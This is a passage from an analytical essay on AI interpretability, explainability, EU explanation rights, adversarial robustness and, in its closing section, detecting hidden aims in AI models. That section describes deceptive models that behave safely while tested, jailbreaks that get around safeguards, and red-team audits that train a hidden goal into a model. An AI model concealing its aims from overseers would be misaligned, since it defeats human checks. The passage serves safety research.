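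The experiments by Méloux and colleagues weaken this argument, because thousands of incompatible explanations fitted the same network. But that network computed "exclusive or", which has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation could easily fit by accident. A wrong explanation would be much less likely to match a language model's behaviour on millions of varied sentences. The argument is therefore stronger for large models, although nobody can check this by listing a large model's rival explanations.

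Others deny that there has to be a single right explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. They recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is convincing when two explanations describe different levels, but it doesn't resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. The closest parallel is in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics assume different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. A researcher who only needs to predict or control a network may accept two conflicting explanations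 that work equally well, but that isn't enough for a researcher who claims to know how the network produces its output.

### What kind of evidence a claim needs

Joshi and colleagues argued in February 2026 that interpretability findings will reliably carry over to new situations only if researchers match their claims to the right kind of causal evidence. They distinguish three levels, using the example of a language model that declines harmful requests:

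1. **Association:** some activations are high when the model declines. This shows that one can predict its behaviour from them.
2. **Intervention:** changing those activations changes how often the model declines. This shows that they have an effect on the prompts tested.
3. **Counterfactual:** for one particular harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it decline.

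Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next. Even a successful intervention does not show that researchers have found the only mechanism, because other parts of the network may be able to produce the same behaviour. It also does not show that the effect will hold for a new kind of prompt.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers change some activations, observe an effect and write that the activations "encode" a concept. The proportion depends on how strongly one reads verbs like "encode", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between claims and evidence to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable results. They also cite practical failures, which are more worrying. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working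 when someone rephrases the question, and probes often fail on data unlike their training data.

Some researchers prefer to judge methods by whether they succeed on well-chosen practical tasks, without claiming to have found the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. This is a good reply when a lot depends on how the network behaves in new situations, but it matters less to someone who wants to fix one fault and can check directly that the fix worked.

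Causal evidence alone is not enough either, since Sutter and colleagues' interventions succeeded perfectly on untrained models. Joshi and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to state which rival explanations their evidence cannot exclude. They illustrate the problem with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, an applicant who can only submit applications cannot tell the separated network from the mixed one, but an engineer who can change *v* can.

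### Mechanisms that nobody can follow

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions don't mention an observer, whereas Miller's definition depends on one, so an explanation can meet the conditions without making the network interpretable in Miller's sense. For example, a record of every calculation that a network performed on one input meets all four conditions, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it is typically too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation, like the full list of operations that Gilpin and colleagues describe. Conversely, an applicant can understand that missed payments caused the refusal without knowing that the network has units.

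People might also fail to understand a short explanation if it relied on concepts they cannot grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Their conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that such concepts do not matter much. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain class, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. People may need plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not prove the conjecture or define the class, but they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if even the weak form is false.

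Some evidence supports this. A network that performs well on new cases has found regularities in its data, so a description much shorter than a list of its answers should exist. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which chess grandmasters improved by studying concepts taken from a chess program. People can therefore learn some machine concepts, though they may not be able to learn every important one.

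Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest that intelligences of a certain kind might be able to understand one another, just as any computer can in principle simulate any other. But a person could simulate a network by working through its calculations by hand without understanding why it gives the answers it does. The analogy supports only the undisputed idea that people could follow each step.

Olah's discussion of features, the meaningful units into which researchers try to divide a network's activations, supports the view that a mechanism can exist even if no one understands it. Olah prefers to define features as the independent parts of what a network represents, because defining them as properties that people can articulate excludes features people don't understand. Researchers could in principle locate such a part, change it and correctly predict the effect without knowing what it stands for.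 By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that people always bring their own concepts and purposes to an explanation, so the best explanation depends partly on who wants it and why.

If another AI could follow a mechanism but people could not, the network would still be interpretable to that AI, since Miller's "observer" need not be a person. An AI that understood the lender's network could predict and correct its mistakes, and people could check the AI's predictions by experiment. That may be enough for anyone who values explanations only for prediction and control.

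The main objection is that people would then have to trust the second AI. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that gives answers without reasons to an oracle, which people can believe only because it has been right before. An explanation that no person can follow leaves them in the same position, and the second AI might be mistaken or misleading. Experiments reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose an AI auditor reports that the lender refused someone because of an internal quantity that has no human name. The lender can confirm this by lowering the quantity and seeing the refusal change to an approval. It still could not tell the applicant what to change, or judge whether the quantity was a fair reason to refuse a loan.

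## Explainability and transparency

Many authors value explainability mainly because they think other good qualities depend on it. Baker and Xiang (2023) make the broadest claim of this kind in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*. Earlier surveys often listed explainability as one of several "pillars" of responsible AI, but Baker and Xiang call it the foundation of all the pillars, which for them are fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. For transparency, the claim is true almost by definition if the word means that people can understand a system's decisions, but mostly false if it means that the system's owner has published information about it or that people can inspect its code.

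### Five meanings of "underpins"

Someone who says that explainability underpins a quality such as fairness could mean any of these:

- Explainability is necessary. The lender cannot treat applicants fairly unless someone can explain its decisions.
- It is sufficient. If someone can explain the decisions, they are fair.
- It is helpful. Explanations make unfair decisions easier to find and correct, though other methods may work too.
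- It is part of the definition. Treating people fairly includes giving them an explanation.
- It is a source of evidence. An explanation gives people grounds for believing that a decision was fair, but does not make it fair.

Sufficiency is the easiest meaning to reject, because a lender that refused everyone over 60 could explain each refusal perfectly and still be unfair. Authors rarely specify which of the other meanings they intend. Baker and Xiang's phrase "an essential foundation" suggests necessity, but they summarise their evidence as showing that explanations help in assessing fairness, robustness and safety, which makes explanations helpful or a source of evidence. On privacy, they report that developers can combine explanations with techniques that protect personal data. This shows that explainability is compatible with privacy, but not that privacy depends on it.

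Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires an understanding of how a trained system works as a whole, which piecemeal explanations do not provide. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) treat transparency and explainability as a single requirement of trustworthy AI, covering both how understandable a system is and the information that explains its decisions. They count safety among the broader aims that underpin this requirement and five others, which reverses the usual order of explainability supporting safety.

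### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people should stop treating interpretability as the problem to solve, partly because the term is too unclear. Defining "interpretable" as "understandable" doesn't help without an account of what it means to understand an algorithm. Pedeferri's summary, also titled *Against Interpretability* (2021), lists three things people might be supposed to understand: the prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. Krishnan compares explaining a neural network causally to a person explaining their answer by describing how their neurons fired. The description could be correct and still not show whether the answer was sensible. Without a settled concept of interpretability, researchers also can't judge whether a technical property, such as having few weights, captures it.

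People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as good grounds for believing a prediction or freedom from discrimination. Zerilli similarly observes that most research on explainability treats it as a means of assessing whether a decision is justified. Krishnan thinks these aims can often be achieved in other ways, which people overlook when they present "one possible solution as the problem itself".

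*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses alternatives to explaining a model, such as checking how often it is right before deciding whether to believe it. According to reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. A lender whose network has correctly predicted repayment for thousands of borrowers would therefore be justified in believing its next prediction.

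The lender can look for discrimination by comparing the network's decisions for men and women, trying it on artificial applicants and checking the training data for bias. When a loan officer and the network disagree, Krishnan thinks it helps to know which features each of them relies on, and tests can reveal this without anyone following the network's calculations. This is also useful to know when they agree, because their agreement is stronger evidence that the decision is right if they rely on different features than if they rely on the same ones.

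Krishnan accepts that interpretability may matter more for finding causal explanations in science and for winning public acceptance. As Pedeferri notes, Krishnan also grants that the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### Replies to Krishnan

The complaint that "interpretability" and "explainability" are vague is fair, but writers can fix this by specifying who has to understand what. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) suggest explaining both terms through the concept of understanding, which philosophers have already studied in detail. They add that the labels don't matter.

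Beisbart and Räz also think Krishnan moves too quickly from the claim that interpretability serves other aims to the conclusion that people should pursue those aims without it. They suggest that interpretability might have value in itself or, like money, be a useful means to almost anything. The first suggestion is weaker, since, as they acknowledge, scientists try to understand only phenomena that seem worth studying, and few people would study a lender's network for its own sake. The comparison with money is better but limited, because an explanation that helps a developer correct a network may be useless to a loan applicant.

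Buijsman replies that a model's general reliability doesn't show which of its individual decisions to trust. If an applicant has just returned from ten years abroad and has no local payment record, a program that detects unusual cases could flag the application but could not show whether the network had handled it sensibly. An explanation might reveal that the network had treated the missing record as a bad one. If the officer and the network both relied on missed payments but gave opposite answers, a list of features would not settle which was right, and two people who disagreed in this way would normally ask each other for reasons.

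Buijsman admits that it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they understand why a model gave an output. The apartment-price experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, because seeing a model's weights often made people worse at correcting its errors.

London argues that people should choose algorithms by their results rather than require explanations, just as doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman replies that those doctors could still explain that they chose aspirin because it had helped similar patients. London's argument fails because a network that makes decisions is more like the doctor than the drug.

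Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could write them into a program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman shows that this is wrong for recognising cats, because people can tell whether someone has identified a cat for good reasons but cannot write down rules that pick out every cat. The argument is more plausible for loans, where a small formula may predict as well as a network, but there it supports using the formula rather than a network without explanations.

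Starting from the aims, as Krishnan advises, can still lead to interpretability. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar approach to medicine and asks which aims opaque models might undermine. The two main ones are making sure that a model works on new patients and helping doctors make good decisions with it. Grote still finds models that are interpretable by design the most promising way to achieve both.

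Contesting a decision, which Buijsman mentions only briefly, is the aim for which interpretability has the fewest substitutes. An applicant who wants to show that a refusal was a mistake has to know what the refusal depended on. Figures on the network's accuracy, or on its treatment of men and women in general, do not provide this information. Krishnan's objection therefore defeats the claim that every worthwhile aim requires interpretability, but not the narrower claim that contesting a decision requires it.

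### Disclosure, access and understanding

People who call for transparency may want the owner to disclose facts about the system, such as its purpose, data sources and error rate. They may want access to the system itself, meaning its code, formula or weights. Or they may want to understand how it reaches its decisions, which is what Lipton means by transparency. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford criticise the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it.

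Each of the three can occur alone. A lender might state on its website that it uses an automated score, that the score depends on income and payment history, and that an outside firm audits it every year. This is disclosure, but readers could not inspect the software or work out why it had refused a particular person.

Many large language models have published weights that anyone can download but nobody can understand. According to Beisbart and Räz, this is because the interactions between a network's units are too complex to match with features that people recognise in the data.

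An applicant can also understand a decision without disclosure or access. If the lender keeps its formula secret but an employee truthfully tells a refused applicant that they would have been approved with one fewer missed payment, the applicant understands an important part of the refusal. They still know nothing about who designed the system, how often it is wrong or what its code looks like.

### Three ways to know a program

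Even experts with full access to a system may understand one aspect of it and not another. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and users' lack of training and focuses on systems that the people who build and use them do not fully understand. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, detect 600 million particle collisions each second and keep about 100. If they used a neural network to select which to discard, they could not reconstruct why it discarded a particular collision. Creel distinguishes three forms of knowledge that such experts may lack.

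Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program follows. For the lender, this means knowing the formula and the threshold.

Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Suppose the lender's program drops fractions when it reads incomes. An applicant who earns €55,000 and has missed two payments should score 2 × 5.5 − 6 = 5 and get the loan, but the program reads 5.5 as 5, calculates a score of 4 and refuses the loan. Someone who knew only the formula would expect an approval and could not explain the refusal. Creel describes a real case in cosmology, where scientists ran the same model on two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed.

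Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion when a program ran, including the data and the hardware. Suppose the refused applicant had missed only one payment, and a clerk had entered it twice. The correct score was 8 − 3 = 5, so the lender should have approved the loan. The formula and the code are correct, so the mistake shows up only in the record of this calculation. Hardware can also cause faults. Cosmic rays can change data stored by telescopes on high-altitude balloons, and scientists could not discover this by reading the program.

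Creel's more serious example is software that predicts reoffending from a person's previous arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the predictions will be biased, but the bias will not be visible in the algorithm or the code. Finding it requires knowledge of how people collected the data and how the software uses them.

A system can have one form of transparency and lack another. An engineer who can calculate a small neural network's output by hand may still not know what rule the network has learned, so Creel concludes that it lacks functional transparency. Climate models can lack it too, even though people write their code. Programmers join separate models of clouds, oceans and ice, and add local fixes that make the combined model run but have no basis in theory. After enough of these fixes, the program may no longer follow the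 algorithm that its documentation describes.

Creel puts transparency before explanation, the reverse of Baker and Xiang's order. An explanation that cites a mechanism has to identify the parts of a system and how they interact, so someone must first be able to see them. Both orders can be correct because they apply to different people. The engineer needs access to the system to produce an explanation, and the applicant needs that explanation to understand the decision.

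It is less clear that a tool for explaining black boxes can make them transparent. Buijsman reports an argument by Durán and Jongsma that such tools lead to an infinite regress. People need a reason to believe a tool's simple account of a network, so they would have to make the tool transparent too. Buijsman replies that some explanations can be checked without another tool. For example, one can check the statement "with one fewer missed payment, the network would have approved" by running the network again. This stops the regress, but Buijsman concedes that such statements do not make the whole algorithm transparent.

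### The right to an explanation in EU law

Robbins argues that a duty to explain should depend on how much a decision affects people, not on the kind of algorithm behind it. EU law follows roughly this pattern. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them rests solely on automated processing. Its preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

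The leading ruling on what this information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit as insufficient. When she asked how, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. It argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more.

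An Austrian court asked an expert what information the woman who had been scored would need. The expert listed the woman's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended a list of the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

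The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex. For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

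The Court based this reading on the purpose of the information. The GDPR gives people the right to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, and they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

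If the lender refuses the loan applicant automatically, it could meet these requirements with a short letter stating that it used an income of €40,000 and two missed payments, and that it would have approved the application with one fewer missed payment or an income of €55,000. Sending the formula with these figures might also be enough, because the Court ruled out *complex* formulas and this one is a single line of arithmetic. The applicant has a separate right to see their personal data and check that they are correct. This check would reveal a payment that a clerk had entered twice, so the right provides part of what Creel calls run transparency.

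A lender that uses a neural network has a harder task. It could base its letter on a decision tree that imitates the network. The letter would be concise and easy to understand, but if the tree gave the wrong reason for the refusal, the letter would not describe the principles actually applied. The ruling therefore appears to require an explanation to be faithful as well as clear, although the Court did not discuss such tools.

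The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions with the information users need for an explanation. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system. It must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This could help an applicant refused by a loan officer who had consulted a score, because the GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions.

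These duties will apply later than the EU first planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, as Mondaq notes. The date for Article 86 is less certain. It belongs to a different part of the Act, with an original starting date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk. The applicant may therefore be unable to use Article 86 before December 2027.

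The AI Act may not cover the loan formula. Kowald and colleagues quote the Act's definition of an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and they take this to include models as simple as logistic regression. A formula that a computer fitted to past loans could therefore qualify, but one that a manager wrote by hand arguably would not, because it involves no inference. The GDPR doesn't make this distinction, so the applicant has the same right to an explanation of an automatic refusal in both cases.

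### What explainability contributes to transparency

Disclosure does not depend on explainability. A lender that uses a neural network nobody can explain can still publish the network's error rates, the sources of its data and the name of the person responsible for it. A lender can also explain every refusal without publishing any of this information. Access does not depend on explainability either, since developers have published the weights of language models that nobody can fully explain.

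When transparency means understanding, it includes explainability by definition, because people understand a system's decisions only to the extent that they grasp why it makes them. The Court's reading of the GDPR similarly treats information about an automated decision as "meaningful" only if it explains that decision. A model as simple as the loan formula still needs no separate explanation. For a neural network, a post-hoc explanation can help by providing evidence about a particular decision, but it is not enough to make the network transparent, because it may be unfaithful and usually leaves the rest of the network unexplained.

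Baker and Xiang's claim is strongest for transparency because explainability and transparency overlap so much. The same argument doesn't work for robustness or safety, since an engineer can measure how often a model fails without understanding any of its decisions.

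## Explainability as a basis for robustness and safety

A measured failure rate covers only the kinds of cases that someone has collected. The argument for basing robustness and safety on explainability is that people who can see what a model relies on may be able to predict failures that no test has produced. A medical case from the 1990s supports this argument well. Research on altered images and on language models supports only a weaker version, in which explanations are one source of evidence among several.

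### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, the network on one dataset assigned the higher risk to the patient who had died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities.

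Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, but it was less accurate than the networks. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took this rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

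The rule was accurate for past patients but dangerous for its planned use. A hospital that followed it would send asthma patients home without the care that had kept their risk low. Measuring accuracy on test patients did not reveal this danger, because the asthma patients in the test data had received intensive care too.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They used logistic regression instead. That model had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

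Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that adds up separate terms:

risk score = baseline + one term for each feature + terms for 10 pairs of features

People can plot each single-feature term as a curve. The model converts the total score *s* into a probability of death, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It was more accurate than logistic regression and about as accurate as the old networks on these data, and it learned the asthma pattern again.

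Suppose the baseline and all of a patient's terms except asthma add up to −2, which is a 12% risk. An asthma term of −0.5 lowers the risk to 8%, and a hospital that admits everyone above 10% would send the patient home. Correcting the term to +0.5 raises the risk to 18%, so the hospital would admit them. Experts have to choose the new value, because data from patients who nearly all received intensive care can't show how many would have died without it.

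The readable model also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the hospitals had coded normal rates as zero, which left no recorded rates in that range.

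This is good evidence that an understandable model can expose faults nobody thought to test for. But the model showed only that asthma lowered the score. The doctors had to supply the reason, since intensive care wasn't among the 46 features. Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on the use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care.

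Someone must also read the model to find its dangerous terms. Caruana and colleagues fitted a similar model to hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, but examined only the top six for each of three patients. They could have missed a dangerous term further down the list. The apartment-price experiments showed that people miss things even in short lists.

### A readable model that fails under attack

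The asthma model would have failed because hospitals changed how they treated people. A model can also fail because someone alters its inputs on purpose. Researchers can make a neural network misclassify an image with high confidence by changing the image so slightly that people see no difference. They call the altered image an adversarial example.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple mathematical case to show how this can happen. To restate it for a lender, suppose the payment record correctly predicts whether an applicant will repay in 95% of cases. The lender also has 10,000 weak signals, such as the time of day when the applicant logs in. Each averages +0.03 for people who will repay and −0.03 for people who won't, with a standard deviation of 1, so a single signal is hardly better than a coin toss.

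The average of all 10,000 signals has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average is right for 99.9% of applicants. If an attacker shifts every signal by 0.06 in the wrong direction, the average for a good applicant moves from +0.03 to −0.03, and the model is right only 0.1% of the time. Such a small shift doesn't affect the payment record, which is either +1 or −1, so it remains right 95% of the time.

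Tsipras and colleagues prove that no model can avoid this trade-off on such data. If a model is at least 99% accurate on ordinary cases, an attack of this size can reduce its accuracy to 19% or less.

The fragile model is easy to understand, since it takes an average and checks the sign. Interpretability is therefore not sufficient for robustness. It does help people find the weakness, including attackers, because anyone who knows the rule and how weak each signal is can work out the attack.

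### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers seem to use many weak signals of this kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a feature *f* useful if it is correlated with the correct label *y*, which is either +1 or −1:

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, and non-robust otherwise.

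To test whether non-robust features predict anything, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to ordinary training images so that a trained network would classify them as something else. For instance, the network might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat, though people would still see a dog. The researchers labelled this picture "cat", did the same throughout the training set, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network did well on unaltered test images, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

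If a network recognises cats partly by patterns that people can't see, a faithful explanation has to include those patterns, and people won't understand it. Ilyas and colleagues point out that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations hide these patterns. They argue that producing explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model requires changing how the model is trained.

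Later work suggests that this explains only some attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that use predictive patterns from attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one network, which they call adversarial bugs. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. If an altered image fools the original network but hardly changes the outputs of the other four, it is probably a bug.

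A sizeable share of very small alterations were bugs, while larger ones mostly used predictive patterns. Bugs were also easily disrupted. Crawford and colleagues designed one set of attacks not to transfer to other networks, then flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images slightly. The network returned to the correct label for 86% of these images, compared with about 5% of ordinary attack images. An account of what a network has learned about cats would not predict a bug, because a bug doesn't correspond to anything in the data about cats.

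People may also be able to see some of the patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are tied to visible ones and may be more interpretable than they look. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, the labels a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw.

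### Which way the dependence runs

Much of the evidence suggests that robustness supports explainability, although the usual claim is the reverse. Adversarial training, which doesn't require anyone to understand the network, searches for the most damaging small change to each training example and adjusts the model to resist it. Tsipras and colleagues found that this made the networks' pixel gradients match what people consider important in an image, whereas the gradients of ordinary networks look mostly like noise. This is probably because people already ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that learns to ignore them stops using some of the patterns that people don't see.

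Gradients that match human perception can also make a model more robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have such gradients, and these classifiers resisted attacks significantly better. However, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found that as models became more robust, their gradients matched human perception better up to an intermediate level of robustness, and then worse.

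A gradient that looks right is also weak evidence that anyone understands the model. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims about robust models being more human-like rest mostly on looking at pictures of their internal representations. A stronger test would ask whether people can predict a robust model's outputs better than an ordinary model's.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team directly tested a version of the usual claim that explainability makes models more robust. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team expected an interpretable classifier to work better on unfamiliar data. The team built probes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of more meaningful features, only a few of which are active at a time. These probes mostly did not generalise better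 than ordinary ones.

Poor interpretability and poor robustness may share a cause. Networks often represent more features than they have units, so the features have to share units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units store three features as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, a reading along A's arrow gives 1. If B is also present, the reading falls to 0.5, because B's arrow points partly away from A's. Such units are hard to interpret because each one mixes several features, and an attacker can lower the reading for A by adding B.

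*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, the experiments showed only that robustness affected superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial vulnerability. If superposition does cause this vulnerability, reducing it could make a network both easier to interpret and harder to fool, but the network would be able to represent less.

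Explainability is a source of evidence about robustness, and it is most useful when the inputs have names and somebody knows enough about them to recognise a bad reason. It is not necessary for robustness, because adversarial training can make a model robust without any explanation, and it is not sufficient, as the lender's 10,000 signals show.

### Explanations that miss the cue or change too easily

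A spurious cue is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. Someone who suspects a cue can test for it without an explanation. The pneumonia researchers could have given a network the same patient record twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predicted risks. An explanation is most valuable when nobody suspects the cue yet, but that is also when people can most easily choose a method that can't show it. LIME, for example, lists image patches, which can't show that a model relies on sepia tones. Caruana's team found the asthma pattern because asthma had its own column in the data.

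Explanations can also be fragile. Suppose a lender's network calculates one refusal score from missed payments and another from court judgments, then uses the higher one. For one applicant the scores are 0.90 and 0.89. The gradient assigns all the influence to missed payments, because a small change in the other score would have no effect. If a minor correction to the court record raises the second score to 0.91, the gradient assigns all the influence to the judgment. The final score rises by only 0.01 and the lender refuses the loan in both cases, but the explanation changes completely.

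Both explanations are faithful to the network at that point, but their fragility makes them easy to manipulate. A lender that preferred to cite court judgments could get that explanation by changing the records very slightly. Shapley values are steadier here. If both scores start from zero, the contribution of missed payments changes from 0.455 to 0.45, and that of the judgment from 0.445 to 0.46.

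But stability isn't enough to recommend a method. The saliency maps that failed Adebayo and colleagues' tests were stable because they depended so little on what the network had learned.

### Looking for hidden aims

Safety is a harder problem than robustness because the systems that worry researchers most may behave well whenever people test them. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues for interpretability on the grounds that people who understand how a model makes decisions can better assess whether it is behaving safely.

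The best-known case for relying on interpretability for safety is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that a model's behaviour is poor evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would behave in whatever way looked safe. He compares relying on it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Looking inside the model might reveal what it concealed. It might also let developers block every "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. At present they can discover each jailbreak only by trying it.

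Amodei wanted a test like a medical scan that would very probably detect a wide range of faults in a model. He expected this within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company had found at most about 3%.

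Amodei's main evidence that such methods could find faults was an audit. A red team of Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a fault into a language model, and several blue teams tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe an experiment with this design by Marks and others, in which the fault was a hidden goal unknown to the investigators. Nanda and colleagues credit sparse autoencoders with helping to extract it.

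The design has a great advantage over most interpretability research, because the red team knows the right answer and the investigators can't succeed just by telling a plausible story about the model. But the exercise was easier than a real audit in one respect, since the investigators knew there was something to find. It also doesn't show that they needed to look inside the model. A comment on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) calls one technique from an auditing study of this kind very powerful, although it uses only the model's text. The investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The comment warns that this might work less well on commercial models, whose developers put far more effort into shaping what they say.

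### Why a clean result proves little

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once believed that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but wrote in a May 2025 post that he no longer did. He accepts that tests of behaviour are unreliable, but argues that people judge interpretability less strictly even though its problems are equally serious. Interpretability tools make errors, and superposition makes features hard to separate. He doubts that any current approach can produce highly reliable safeguards for AI far more intelligent than people, and suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable".

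Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted by the blogger James Henry in *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). To illustrate why, suppose that 10% of models have a hidden aim, and that a scan detects 60% of those aims and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other models. An alarm raises the chance that a model has a hidden aim to 87%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 4%. To lower it to around one in 10,000, the scan would have to detect 99.9% of hidden aims, and nobody can measure the detection rate for aims that haven't been found.

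One reply to Nanda's post suggests that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deceptive mechanism. Another commenter agrees in principle, but says that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers try to explain. Nanda adds that many individually sensible parts might combine into something harmful.

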